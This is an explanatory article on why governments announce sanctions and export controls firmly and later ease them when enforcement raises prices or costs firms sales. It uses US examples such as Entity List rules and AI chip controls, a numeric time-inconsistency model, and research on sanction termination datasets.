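# Credibility of export controls and sanctions when enforcement imposes market costs

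## What are sanctions and export controls, and when is one credible?

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government puts on trade, finance or other dealings with a foreign country, company or person to serve a foreign-policy aim. Export controls are rules about which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. Governments announce both in firm language and often soften them later. In autumn 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its main export blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. According to *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026), the change could have covered more than 20,000 Chinese entities; China retaliated with controls on rare earths, which are used in products ranging from consumer goods to fighter jets, and Washington paused its new rule.

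The sender is the government that imposes a measure, and the target is the country, company or person it is aimed at. Enforcement usually hurts others as well. For example, fuel can become more expensive, exporters can lose customers, and factories can run short of parts. These losses outside the target are market costs, and the sender's own voters, firms and allies bear many of them. A measure is credible when the target, firms and allies believe the sender will probably enforce it and keep it even after it becomes costly.

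### The agencies and their instruments

Two agencies run most of the American system of sanctions and export controls. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers financial and trade sanctions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on civilian goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

OFAC's best-known blacklist is the Specially Designated Nationals list. According to OFAC, any American who holds property of a person on the list must freeze it and report it within ten business days. The owner keeps legal title but cannot sell, move or use the asset. Americans may not do business with the person unless an exception applies, and the freeze also covers any company in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more. Other programmes cover whole territories, which as of October 2026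 were Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk republics in Ukraine.

The Entity List, BIS's blacklist, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending a listed party goods that fall under US export rules, but it does not freeze the party's assets. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, November 2025 version), officials usually review applications under a presumption of denial, which means they refuse them unless there is a special reason to grant them. An American firm may still have other dealings with a listed company, though BIS advises caution, and a bank may wire it money if the payment has no link to an unlawful export. In September 2025, for instance, the government listed the National Time Service Center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences over its acquisition of US goods for military space and quantum work. The notice in the Federal Register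 (2025), the government's official journal, set a licence requirement for every item under US export rules, with a presumption of denial.

A licence requirement is therefore only as strict as the officials who review the applications, and they can relax it without changing the list. Removing a name is harder because the committee in charge, with members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. This makes individual listings more likely to last, but a government can still change how far a listing reaches without removing any names, as the 2025 pause did.

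Two further instruments loosen rules. A general licence is a published permission that lets anyone do a type of otherwise forbidden business without applying, often for a fixed time. A specific licence permits such business for one applicant. A suspension pauses a rule but doesn't repeal it, so the government can restore it without writing a new one.

Private companies do most of the daily enforcement. US financial institutions spend up to $60 billion a year on sanctions compliance, according to Kilcrease, while the main federal agencies that run sanctions and export controls together have about $500 million a year. *Sanctions Overcompliance* (Verdier 2023) argues that relying on big banks and multinationals appeals to the government because they are within reach of US law and have the resources to build their own screening systems. The largest banks routinely check wire transfers against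 sanctions lists and block prohibited transfers.

They also tend to go further than the law requires. Verdier gives the example of an American manufacturer with a joint venture in Russia. The venture is a Russian company and may lawfully sell to sanctioned Russian customers. But its chief executive is American and may not take part in such sales, and nobody can be sure that OFAC would believe she had stepped aside. Many such questions arise, and some US companies chose to leave Russia altogether. CSIS's *Methinks Thou Dost Comply Too Much* recounts that banks came to refuse whole categories of business because sanctioned people change their names, official advice is often ambiguous and checking gets expensive.

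This matters for credibility because companies act on what they expect the government to do next. Verdier lists the expectation of wider sanctions as one motive for overcompliance. A firm that expected a waiver within months would instead have a reason to keep its contacts and wait. Caution also persists after the reason for it is gone. Food and medicine are nominally exempt from the US embargo on Cuba, yet Kilcrease finds that cumbersome licensing and nervous banks still impede that trade. A sender that lifts a rule as promised may therefore still be unable to make the banks return.

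### Coercion and denial

A government imposes a coercive sanction to change the target's behaviour, and is supposed to lift it when the target complies. It imposes a denial control to keep a good or technology from the target for as long as that matters, whatever the target does. The Diplomat's *Why US Export Control Policy Matters* (2020) uses the economist Thomas Schelling's terms to draw this distinction. It says export controls tend to be "brute force", which weakens an opponent directly, while sanctions are meant to persuade. A government can use sanctions or export controls for either purpose, so a measure's legal form does not show which purpose it serves.

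Coercion works only if the target believes that it will be punished if it refuses and that the punishment will stop if it gives in. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that scholars and officials have focused far too much on the first belief. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a government takes to make its threat convincing undermine its promise to stop. In one of his cases, Iraq in the 1990s, leaders came to think that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose defiance. IGCC's *Between Power and Promise* argues that the 2018 US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal did similar damage to US assurances, because it showed Tehran that a later administration could change the terms.

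The assurance need not be perfect. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after American and British officials had worked hard to convince Muammar Qaddafi that they would not attack him if he did. Eight years later their air forces helped to topple him, which probably made later promises of this kind harder to believe.

A reputation for lifting measures weakens a control meant to deny technology to a rival. Kilcrease compares 20 American campaigns of economic pressure, including four technology denial cases. She notes that US officials never expected denial controls to stop a rival from seeking military advantage, and until recently treated them as non-negotiable. Arguably, the firms and allies that must give up sales to make a control work are the ones who most need convincing that it will last. Kilcrease writes that the recent American easing of chip controls confused partners who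 had already aligned their own policies. Convincing the target can backfire, because a Chinese company that believes it will never again be able to rely on American suppliers has a strong reason to pay for domestic substitutes.

So an arrangement that strengthens one kind of measure can undermine the other. In the 1990s Congress wrote the Cuba embargo into statute, which limited later presidents' ability to offer relief. The statute is a commitment device, meaning it makes it hard or impossible for a government to go back on its word, and it has held. But it has also left Washington with little to offer Havana, and the embargo's aim of regime change remains unmet after more than six decades. Mixing the aims also casts doubt on controls that are meant to last. Kilcrease reports that the second Trump administration introduced some export controls expressly as leverage over Beijing and then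 removed them in negotiations. A firm or ally that has watched this will wonder which of the remaining controls could also be negotiated away.

Whatever a measure's aim, the sender promises to impose it, enforce it and keep it in place. The sender may let the initial threat lapse, as President Trump did with tariffs on European countries over Greenland. It may impose the measure but fail to enforce it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States put 1,070 entities on the Entity List for supporting the war; the second Trump administration had made only five additions of this kind by the end of 2025. Or the sender may enforce the measure for a while and then give it up. This last failure involves time inconsistency, which means that the policy it is best to announce today is no longer the one the sender will want to carry out later. It is also the easiest failure to see, because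 the sender has to publish the change, whereas weak enforcement leaves the text of the rule untouched and can go on for years before outsiders are sure of it.

### Market costs and who bears them

Higher prices spread the burden of sanctions most widely, because when a sanction takes oil or metal off the market, every buyer pays more, including buyers in allied countries that had no say in the decision. Governments may weaken a sanction before imposing it because they fear this. In 2022, the United States and its partners exempted energy transactions from their financial sanctions on Russia, largely to protect European supplies.

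Lost sales fall on a few exporters, their workers and their shareholders, who know what they are losing and can lobby against it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, puts China's share of the sector's revenue at nearly a third. Critics of the chip controls warn that without this income US firms will cut research and fall behind, but that has not happened so far. Kilcrease cites an early analysis in which research spending at the affected firms stayed strong, mostly because of high worldwide demand for AI. Lobbyists will naturally present the loss of a market and the harm said to follow from it as one claim, though the two are separate.

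Broken supply chains hurt manufacturers who may have no dealings with the target's government. When the United States restricted China's access to chip technology in October 2022, Taiwanese- and Korean-owned factories in China nearly had to shut or risk breaking the rules. Washington exempted them, partly for the sake of its allies and partly to avoid a sudden disruption to the world's chip supply. The target can also cause shortages on purpose, as China did with rare earths.

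The remaining kind is a fall in asset values. Investors mark down the shares of exposed companies as soon as they expect trouble, often well before those companies lose any orders, and a company that must quickly sell its stake in a sanctioned market will seldom get full price. Shareholders and lenders bear this loss. It is the quickest to appear and probably the hardest to attribute to any one measure, because markets move for many reasons at once.

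### Easing without repeal

Governments seldom need to repeal a measure to relieve these costs. They can waive a requirement for a particular country, company or period. In 1996 Congress gave Americans the right to sue foreign firms that profited from property seized in Cuba, but Europe objected, and the executive branch suspended the provision until 2019. Governments can also extend a wind-down period, which gives firms more time to end their business with the target. Repeated extensions can keep that business going, as OFAC's did in 2018 for customers of the Russian aluminium company Rusal. Finally, governments can issue a narrow licence that permits specific transactions. The Biden administration let the oil company Chevron produce crude in Venezuela and ship it to the United States on condition that it paid nothing to Nicolás Maduro's government.

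A government can stop enforcing a control without formally repealing it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. The next administration indicated that it would not enforce the rule but left it in the regulations for well over a year, formally rescinding it only in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

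Redefinition changes what the words of a rule cover. Officials can raise the technical threshold above which a product needs a licence, or narrow the meaning of ownership or end use, so that a previously illegal shipment becomes legal under the same headline policy. Redefinition can also tighten a rule. The rule of November 2026 also included what BIS presented as a clarification of the phrase "for an entity", which extended an existing chip control to cases where a Chinese-headquartered company is the purchaser or the main remote user of the computing power. BIS told companies that had read the phrase more narrowly to report themselves.

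Counting only formal repeals would miss nearly all of this. But an exception counts as a retreat only when it departs from what the sender had announced. OFAC issues general licences in most of its programmes, many of them for humanitarian work, and a permission planned from the first day is weak evidence about the sender's resolve.

### What makes a reversal economic

A reversal occurs when the sender drops, pauses or substantially weakens a measure it had announced. The reversal is economic if the sender acts mainly to reduce market costs and the target has not done what the sender asked. The relevant evidence is what officials said at the time, whether the reversal followed a rise in prices or a burst of lobbying, and whether the target had met the stated demand.

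None of them is enough alone. Officials prefer to describe a retreat as strategy. Price rises and lobbying campaigns are so frequent that one or the other will precede almost any decision. A target's failure to comply shows only that the sender was not rewarding compliance; the sender may have given way because of a war, a change of president or a humanitarian disaster. American policy on Cuba has loosened and tightened several times with no change in Cuban conduct, which Kilcrease attributes to domestic politics.

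A government's reason for easing sanctions is clearest when all the evidence supports the same explanation. In 2026 the United States paused sanctions on some Russian energy transactions while it tried to manage the energy crisis that came with the Iran war, although Russia had not ended its war in Ukraine. The South African case is equally clear, but there the sanctions were lifted as apartheid ended. The evidence on Chevron's licence in Venezuela is mixed. Officials described the licence as reversible and tied to political progress, and Maduro did sign an electoral agreement in October 2023. But the push for relief had sped up after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Washington anxious about oil. The United States reimposed most of the sanctions after Maduro's fraudulent election in July 2024, which suggests it meant its conditions. Both political progress and oil supply probably motivated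 the relief.

The third question is different for denial controls, because the sender has made no demand for the target to meet. It is whether the security reason for the control has lapsed, for example because the target can now make the item itself or buy an equivalent elsewhere. Official explanations need careful reading here too. The second Trump administration defended its easing of AI chip controls as a way to keep China "addicted" to American technology, a strategic argument that also fits chip companies' interest in selling to China. Kilcrease concludes that commercial considerations drove the decision.

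## Why would a government drop a control it meant to keep?

A government can announce a control in good faith, forecast its costs correctly and still drop it later. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the classic explanation of this time inconsistency, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that officials who always choose the best policy for the current situation can do worse, by their own standards, than officials who follow a fixed rule. When the two won the Nobel Prize in economics, the prize committee (2004) gave tax rates and monetary policy as examples of the decisions they studied.

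Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. Society is best off if nobody builds houses there, but once the houses exist, it makes sense to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. If everyone believed the government would never protect houses there, nobody would live on the plain and it would need no dams.

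In the two-period version of Kydland and Prescott's argument, people's decisions in the first period (x₁) depend partly on the policy they expect in the second (π₂). The best overall plan takes this influence into account. By the second period, however, x₁ has already happened, so officials who choose afresh have no reason to consider it. They leave out the effect of π₂ on x₁ multiplied by the effect of x₁ on welfare, and their choice matches the best plan only if that product is zero. Kydland and Prescott call the policy that officials end up choosing "consistent", although it is usually worse than the best plan.

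The officials in this argument weigh every later effect of what they do. But nothing makes future officials consider how expectations of their choices affect what people do today. People need only a rough idea of how officials respond to conditions, and a change of administration can alter that idea immediately.

For an export control, x₁ is what firms do in the early years, such as whether they look for customers outside the target country, and π₂ is whether the government later keeps the control when its cost jumps. Firms that still depend on the target are like the houses on the flood plain. If there are many of them when a crisis comes, relief will seem sensible to the government, and a firm that expects relief has little reason to look for customers elsewhere.

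### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a control brings a security benefit of 10 a year. Its market cost is 4 in four years out of five and 20 in the fifth, or 7.2 on average, so the control is worth having, with an average net gain to the sender of 2.8 a year. Backing down brings the sender a one-time loss of 5 from angry voters, annoyed allies and weaker future threats, since targets consider a sender's past record when they judge its next threat. Assume for now that the government considers only the current year and that a control, once dropped, does not come back.

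| The sender's choice | Ordinary year (market cost 4) | Bad year (market cost 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the control | +6 | −10 |
| Drop it, if backing down costs 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Drop it, if backing down costs 12 | −12 | −12 |

The sender keeps the control as long as the market cost is no higher than the security benefit plus the cost of backing down, a total of 15. The market cost exceeds 15 in a bad year, so the control survives ten years only if all ten are ordinary. The chance of that is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If backing down costs 12, the threshold rises to 22 and the control always holds.

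At the start, the sender would like to commit itself to keeping the control, because keeping it for all ten years is worth 28 on average, while keeping it only until the first bad year is worth about 17. But when a bad year comes, the sender prefers to drop the control, because it loses 5 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it.

A government may drop a control it meant to keep in large part because it is short-sighted. If it counted later years, it would keep the control through a bad year as long as at least two more years of the control lay ahead, because the expected gains from those years would make up for the bad year's loss. An administration that faces an election in the autumn, or expects its successor to get the credit, may not count those gains.

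### When firms and the target can see it coming

Firms' expectations can decide the outcome even if nothing about the government changes. Suppose firms that expect the government to keep the control find other customers and suppliers, which cuts the cost of a bad year from 20 to 12. Since 12 is below the threshold of 15, the government keeps the control, as they expected. If firms instead expect a waiver, they don't look for alternatives, so a bad year costs 20 and the government grants the waiver.

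A far-sighted government can face the same problem. If it can suspend the control in a bad year and restore it afterwards, it loses 5 each time it does so. When firms have not prepared, it always does better to suspend in a bad year, and it gains 3.8 a year on average. If firms had trusted it to keep the control in place, they would have prepared, and it would have gained 4.4 a year on average, leaving aside what the preparation costs them.

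Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions* that firms in both the sender's and the target's country may prepare for sanctions by stockpiling raw materials, cultivating other suppliers and markets, redirecting investment and arranging extra credit. All of this costs money even if the sanctions are never imposed.

The target can also try to push the sender's market costs past the threshold of 15. In an ordinary year, it must add more than 11 to those costs, perhaps by cutting off a raw material. In a year when an oil shock or a shortage has already raised them to 14, it needs to add just over 1. Retaliation therefore costs the target least when the sender is already in difficulty. The target will try it if it costs less than living under the control.

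Raising the cost of backing down to 12 makes this harder, because the target must now add more than 18 in an ordinary year. The higher threshold deters the target only if the target knows about it. If the target believes the threshold is still 15 and adds 12, the sender bears a cost of 16 and keeps the control, so both sides lose money without changing the outcome. A resolute sender therefore wants the target to know its threshold, while a weak one prefers to leave the target uncertain.

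### Enforcing against one's own firms

A government can stop enforcing a control, which draws less attention than repealing it. *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon 2014) uses game theory to explain why a government may not want to enforce sanctions against its own companies. When those companies leave the target country's market, foreign competitors that the sanctions don't cover can take their customers, so the companies may lose more business as enforcement gets stricter.

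The outcome depends on the share of the target's market that the sender's firms hold. If they supply very little, the target will hardly notice when they leave. The university course notes *Sanctions Enforcement* explain that if they supply most of it, they have so much to lose that they probably won't comply. Their government will also hesitate to make them. Sanctions are most likely to succeed at a moderate share, where the loss of trade hurts the target but the sender is still willing to enforce the ban.

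Senders rarely get to impose sanctions that they would enforce and that would hurt the target, because a target that foresees both has reason to give in to the threat alone. Targets tend to refuse when the trade is either trivial or very large, so senders go on to impose sanctions in those disputes. Bapat and Kwon conclude that senders impose sanctions mostly where the sanctions are likely to fail.

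The model's implications were tested on the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data set, which suits the theory because it includes threats as well as imposed sanctions. A list of imposed sanctions alone would leave out the cases in which, according to the theory, coercion works best, so any success rate calculated from it would be too low.

Only half of this argument applies to denial controls. A target can't avoid a denial control by giving in, so a sender may impose one at any market share, including the very large shares at which its own firms have the most to lose. The sender is still reluctant to enforce the control, probably most of all at those very large shares.

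Firms can also get around a ban without openly defying it. *Sanctions Enforcement* cites Barry and Kleinberg's argument that companies from sanctioning countries shift investment to third countries that still trade with the target. Most governments lack the means to detect this. Even OFAC has limited resources, according to Olson (2026), who summarises research by Keith Preble and Bryan Early. They find that OFAC concentrates on prominent firms, or "whales", because a case against one deters more violations than a case against a small company. This approach is efficient in ordinary years but may be fragile in bad ones, since the most prominent firms are often those whose competitiveness worries the government most.

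A government can undermine a promise that covers only the text of a rule by quietly not enforcing the rule. In the worked example, suppose the sender loses 12 if it formally repeals the control but only 1, from embarrassment, if it lets enforcement slide. In a bad year it will let enforcement slide. The control then survives on paper but has no effect, despite the larger loss attached to repeal.

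### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a sender can make itself credible, tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will face only if they back down. The usual example is audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for retreating from a public position. Leaders sink costs by spending money at the outset that they cannot recover whatever happens next, for example on mobilising troops.

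In the worked example, raising the cost of backing down from 5 to 12 is tying hands, and it changes what the sender does in a bad year. Sinking costs doesn't change that decision, because the money is gone whether the sender holds or drops the control. But it can reveal how much the government values the control. Suppose setting up the control costs 50, say to compensate exporters. The sender in the example can expect at most 44 from the control over ten years, even if firms prepare, so it would never begin. A government that valued the control at 16 a year would expect 88. Its threshold would be 21, so it would also hold in a bad year. Anyone who saw a government pay the 50 could reasonably conclude that it meant to keep the control.

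In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands. But doing so also makes war more likely, because a leader who cannot retreat may have to fight. With sanctions, the equivalent risk is a long, expensive standoff that neither side wanted.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders nearly always avoided threats that would lock them in. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said, and no dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a minor part in a few cases, where the public was hawkish from the start.

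If the same is true of sanctions, the figure of 5 in the worked example may be too high. Voters who are paying more for petrol might be glad to see the government retreat. But that finding comes from military crises, in which keeping one's word could mean war, and voters may judge a trade measure differently. In the survey experiments in *The Problem of Sanctions Relief*, a manuscript about the trade dispute between the United States and China, American respondents wanted their government to keep existing sanctions until China had delivered what it promised. This suggests some public support for holding firm in a trade deal, but it doesn't show how people will vote after a year of higher prices.

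Governments can also make it harder for themselves to drop a policy by giving a domestic group a stake in it. Dorussen and Mo (2001), in *Ending Economic Sanctions*, model the end of sanctions as part of a bargain between two states. In one version, a government uses groups that care about the dispute to constrain itself, because it cannot make concessions without offending them. In another, sanctions create opportunities for side payments, from which the government gains politically. Such strategies improve a state's bargaining position but make the dispute harder to settle. Dorussen and Mo tested the model on sanctions that began between 1914 and 1990 and found clear evidence that these commitment strategies affect how long sanctions last.

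A domestic group that wants restrictions kept can block relief from a coercive sanction, as the Cuba statute does, but its resistance mostly helps a denial control. Denial controls have fewer natural supporters, though. Domestic producers will defend an import ban because it protects them from competition, whereas an export ban takes customers away from them. Domestic buyers may gain a little from an export ban because they face less competition for the goods, but they seldom organise to keep it.

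Governments may not want to tie their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoided doing so throughout the Cold War, even though a generation of scholars, following Thomas Schelling, believed they did it all the time. In Reiter's view, leaders are so afraid of being dragged into the wrong war that they prefer to keep a way out. The wrong sanction is far less dangerous, which may be why Congress was willing to write the Cuba embargo into law. Still, lawmakers also keep a way out of sanctions whenever they give the president power to waive them.

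### Can high costs make a sender more believable?

The political scientist Lisa Martin argues that market costs can be a reason to believe the sender as well as a reason to doubt it. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin 1993) is about how a leading sender persuades other countries to join its sanctions. These countries would rather let the leader bear the burden, so it has to promise rewards or make threats that they believe it will carry out. By choosing measures that visibly hurt its own economy, or committing itself through an international institution, the leader ensures that it will look worse if it later reneges, so its partners can trust it more.

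Martin examined 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 and found that costly measures were associated with high levels of international cooperation. In her book on the same cases, *Coercive cooperation* (Martin, 1992), she concludes that credibility depends mainly on institutions and on the main sender's willingness to bear heavy costs.

Martin points out limits to this evidence. Her cost variable measures how expensive a strategy the sender chose, not the audience costs themselves, and she assumes that a more expensive strategy would bring higher audience costs if the sender reneged. The sample contains only imposed sanctions, so it leaves out cases in which nobody took the lead. Her estimates of how many countries will join are so imprecise that she offers them only as illustrations.

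Martin's argument can be reconciled with the worked example. A government that imposes a control knowing that it will cost 4 a year shows resolve, because it must value the control at 4 or more. Its partners learn much less about what it will do when the cost reaches 20. Martin measures whether other countries join, and a coalition that forms readily can still break up in the first year of high costs.

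Market costs also differ from Fearon's sunk costs because the sender does not pay them all at the start. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds "installment costs" to Fearon's two types and finds in experiments that high installment costs can also make a signal more credible. A sender that has paid for a control for several years has given firms better evidence that it will keep the control than one that has just announced it, especially if one of those years was bad.

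Past costs may even make the sender less willing to back down. The Loop's *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them* argues that sanctions become harder to remove as the sender's costs accumulate. A rational government would ignore money it cannot recover, but a politician who has asked exporters to make sacrifices for five years may be embarrassed to tell them it was for nothing. In the worked example, suppose the cost of backing down starts at 5 and rises by 1 each year. From the sixth year on, the sender would keep the control even in a bad year. The control would then be at risk only in the first five years, and its chance of lasting all ten would be about 33 percent instead of 11 percent.

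### Do denial controls escape the problem?

A coercive sanction is an expense that benefits the sender only if the target gives in, whereas a denial control can benefit the sender every year, because each year without the technology leaves the target weaker. Kustra (2022) builds a model around this difference in *Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints*. The target divides its income between ordinary goods and the resources it needs for a policy the sender dislikes, such as fissile material for a nuclear weapon. If a sanction makes those resources more expensive, the target buys fewer and can pursue the policy less.

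If a sanction benefits the sender more than it costs, the sender prefers to impose it even if the target never changes its mind. Kustra calls such a threat inherently credible. The sender must then convince the target that it will *not* impose the sanction if the target cooperates. That promise is credible only if the sender values the target's concession at least as much as the sanction. If no such concession is possible, the sender imposes sanctions at once and keeps them indefinitely. Kustra explains restrictions on military exports in this way. The sender never supplies weapons to an enemy because no later punishment would be enough to stop the enemy from using them.

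The model fits some facts that are hard to explain with theories of coercion. In 34 percent of the cases in TIES, the sender imposed sanctions without any prior threat, which makes little sense if the aim was to change the target's mind. American sanctions also reduced Cuba's ability to support other communist governments and rebel movements, although Cuba never stopped supporting them as Washington demanded. Kustra notes that data sets often leave out long-standing military export controls because these controls are so routine. Statistics on how often senders give up may therefore miss some of the controls that lasted longest.

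But the model does not include bad years. It holds the sender's costs constant from one period to the next and leaves out elections and lobbyists. The control in the worked example is also a denial control. It is worth 6 to the sender in an ordinary year without any concession from the target, yet the sender still drops it when the market cost reaches 20. A denial control avoids this problem only if its benefit exceeds its cost even in the worst year, not just on average.

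The benefit may also shrink as the target learns to make the item itself. If the benefit falls by 1 each year, so does the threshold, and from the fifth year on the sender would give way even in a bad year that cost only 12. Kustra partly answers this by arguing that a control can go on hurting the target after it has found a substitute, because making something it could have bought more cheaply abroad leaves it less for everything else. But officials would find that benefit hard to demonstrate, because it consists of things the target didn't build, such as weapons, while exporters can document their lost orders.

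Denial controls therefore start from a stronger position than coercive sanctions, but they are more vulnerable to lapses, which can do lasting damage. A sender can resume the pressure of a coercive sanction after a pause, but it can't take back machines the target bought while a denial control was suspended.

### Rigid promises and escape clauses

A rigid promise forces the sender to keep the control even in years when nearly everyone would prefer a pause. Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules allows a more flexible promise, because a rule can set out different actions for different conditions as long as people can observe those conditions. A sender could announce from the start that the control will lapse in any year when, for example, a published price index passes a certain level, and that it will resume afterward. A suspension under this clause does not reduce the sender's credibility,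 because the sender is doing what it announced.

In the worked example, the sender gains 6 in ordinary years and nothing in bad ones with such a clause. That averages 4.8 a year, compared with 2.8 under a rigid promise.

The escape clause's advantage shrinks once firms and the target respond. If firms believe a rigid promise, they prepare for bad years, which raises the promise's value to 4.4 a year. The escape clause gives them no reason to prepare, because the control won't apply in those years. The clause's lead falls to 0.4 a year, and it disappears if each suspension does more than 2 points of lasting damage, a fifth of one year's security benefit. Stockpiling by the target during a suspension could easily do that much damage. The clause also gives the target a reason to trigger a suspension. If bad years rise from one in five to a little over one in four, the rigid promise is better.

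An escape clause makes most sense when the target quickly uses up what it buys during a pause, as with food or fuel, and cannot cause the event that triggers the clause. A rigid promise suits durable technology and targets that can retaliate. The choice also depends on whether the government can make a rigid promise at all, which is far from certain for AI chips.

Many real waivers are vaguer. They let officials suspend a measure when they judge that doing so is in the national interest, but set no criteria for that judgment. Snyder and Borghard list excuses leaders use to escape a threat, such as claiming that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a token gesture had already fulfilled the threat. They add that a threat carries less weight if others foresee the loophole. In the worked example, a waiver that officials can use at will reduces the cost of backing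 down to zero, and the threshold falls from 15 to 10. A bad year would then end the control even if firms had prepared and reduced the control's cost to 12, so they would have no reason to prepare.

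## How often do governments lift sanctions without getting what they asked for?

Governments eventually lift most of the sanctions they impose, more than half the time without full compliance from the target. The most detailed record is the International Sanctions Termination (IST) data set. Political scientists Hana Attia and Julia Grauvogel compiled it at GIGA, a German research institute. According to GIGA's *The Termination of International Sanctions*, more than 74 percent of the almost 400 sanctions in the data set had been lifted by 2018, but the target had fully complied in fewer than a third of all cases.

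The *International Sanctions Termination Dataset* (IST; Attia and Grauvogel 2021) contains 399 cases. It covers every sanction that the United States, the European Union, the United Nations or a regional organisation had in force between 1990 and 2018, including those that began earlier. When several senders sanction the same country, each sender's sanctions are a separate case, because senders may have different goals and stop at different times. IST relies mainly on the official documents that impose, extend, change or remove a sanction, whereas earlier data sets relied on news reports.

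Official documents give reliable dates but are a weaker guide to whether the sender got what it wanted. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel 2019) found that more than a third of American decisions to impose sanctions state no clear objective. When the demand is vague, researchers coding the outcome have to decide for themselves what would have met it.

Complete compliance is also a strict test, since senders often settle for part of what they wanted. *Easier In Than Out* counts partial compliance too, using an earlier version of the data with 292 cases. Senders had lifted about 85 percent of those sanctions by 2018, but fewer than half had ended with any degree of compliance. So more than a third of the 292 ended without a meaningful concession. For example, the European Union resumed development aid to Sudan in 2002 although its government was still notorious for violating human rights.

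The share of sanctions that senders have lifted depends partly on when the count ends. The 292 cases all began by 2015, but the 399 include sanctions from 2016 to 2018 that had little time to end. *How Do International Sanctions End?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) cites a separate count of 119 EU, UN and US sanctions, of which senders had lifted almost three-quarters by the end of 2014. These figures are close enough to trust the general picture, but they don't show how many of the retreats were for economic reasons.

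### What makes senders give up

In *The termination of international sanctions*, Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020) study why sanctions end, using a competing-risks model, which handles cases that can end in more than one way. At any point the target may comply, the sender may capitulate by lifting the sanction without getting what it wanted, or the sanction may continue. The model separately estimates how each factor changes the chances of compliance and of capitulation.

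Most earlier studies treated all endings alike, which can hide changes in how sanctions end. Suppose that in a normal year 5 of every 100 sanctions end in compliance and 5 in capitulation, and that after some event 2 end in compliance and 8 in capitulation. A study that counted only endings would find 10 in both cases and conclude that the event made no difference.

Attia and her co-authors found that targets are more likely to comply when their economies are weak and their politics are volatile. Senders are more likely to capitulate when they are politically aligned with the target and when their own leadership changes. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in their review of the field, *Understanding economic sanctions*, see this as a problem for bargaining theory, because if sanctions were just a way for two governments to impose costs on each other until one gave in, similar factors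 should explain both compliance and capitulation.

Attia and colleagues link two factors to capitulation, and neither is a market cost. Their main findings include the target's economic troubles but not the sender's. Market costs may still matter, because a change of leadership can determine when a government acts on costs it has borne for years. Attia and Grauvogel point out that a new ruling coalition often reassesses what a long-standing sanction costs and achieves. A new leader also loses less by backing down, because they never made the promise. If a successor in the worked example would lose only 1 by dropping the control instead of 5, the threshold falls from 15 to 11. A cost of 13, which the previous government tolerated, is then enough to end the control.

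Political alignment is also hard to interpret, because a target that moves closer to the sender has given it something valuable, even if it never met the original demand. Some of the sender capitulations in the data may therefore be bargains over another issue.

A single American policy may also strongly affect the finding about leadership. In 2003 the United States sanctioned more than 35 countries to make them grant Americans immunity from the International Criminal Court. President Obama lifted sanctions of this kind on 44 countries within months of taking office in 2009. The data set treats each target as a separate case, and the version with 292 cases contained only 150 American ones, so Obama's decision could account for a large share of all American capitulations. Those sanctions mostly withheld aid, so market costs probably had little to do with the decision to lift them.

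McGillivray and Stam (2004), whose study Grauvogel and Attia summarise, found that non-democratic senders are much more likely to lift sanctions after a change of leader, but found no such effect in democracies. The Soviet Union, a non-democratic sender, ended its sanctions on Yugoslavia after Stalin's death. Their finding on democracies is hard to reconcile with the newer result, because most senders in IST are democracies or organisations with many democratic members, unless a few policies like the one on court immunity explain much of the newer result.

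Krustev and Morgan (2011) add that bargaining between the two governments matters most in ending a sanction early on, but its influence declines as the sanction ages and shifts in domestic politics matter more. This fits the observation in *Easier In Than Out* that sanctions tend to succeed early or not at all. American sanctions last eight years on average, long enough to include two presidential elections, so the original backers of a typical sanction could lose power at least once before it ends.

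As a sanction ages, reluctance to write off past costs also favors keeping it, while what researchers call sanctions fatigue favors lifting it. Fatigue sets in when the public becomes more aware of the costs at home and less willing to give up business for a political aim. Statistics on duration alone cannot separate the two effects, because a sanction that lasts ten years may have lasted despite strong fatigue or never caused any.

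Attia and Grauvogel (2023), in *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, found that sanctions last longer when the sender changes its goals or invests in monitoring, and end sooner when the sender states clearly what would end them. A clear requirement helps a target that wants to comply. It may also help a sender that wants to stop, because the sender can say the target met the requirement.

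Only about 5 percent of American decisions to impose sanctions contain an expiry date, and around 10 percent require a review. Most American sanctions therefore continue unless someone acts to end them. This keeps sanctions in place when officials neglect them or a divided government cannot agree, but it does not stop a president who thinks they cost too much from lifting them.

### Does backing down weaken later threats?

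One assumption in the worked example was that backing down makes a sender's future threats less believable. Peterson (2013) studied American sanction threats and found that targets are more willing to give in to a sender with a strong record of acting on its threats. This is the most direct evidence that a sender's reputation carries over from one dispute to the next.

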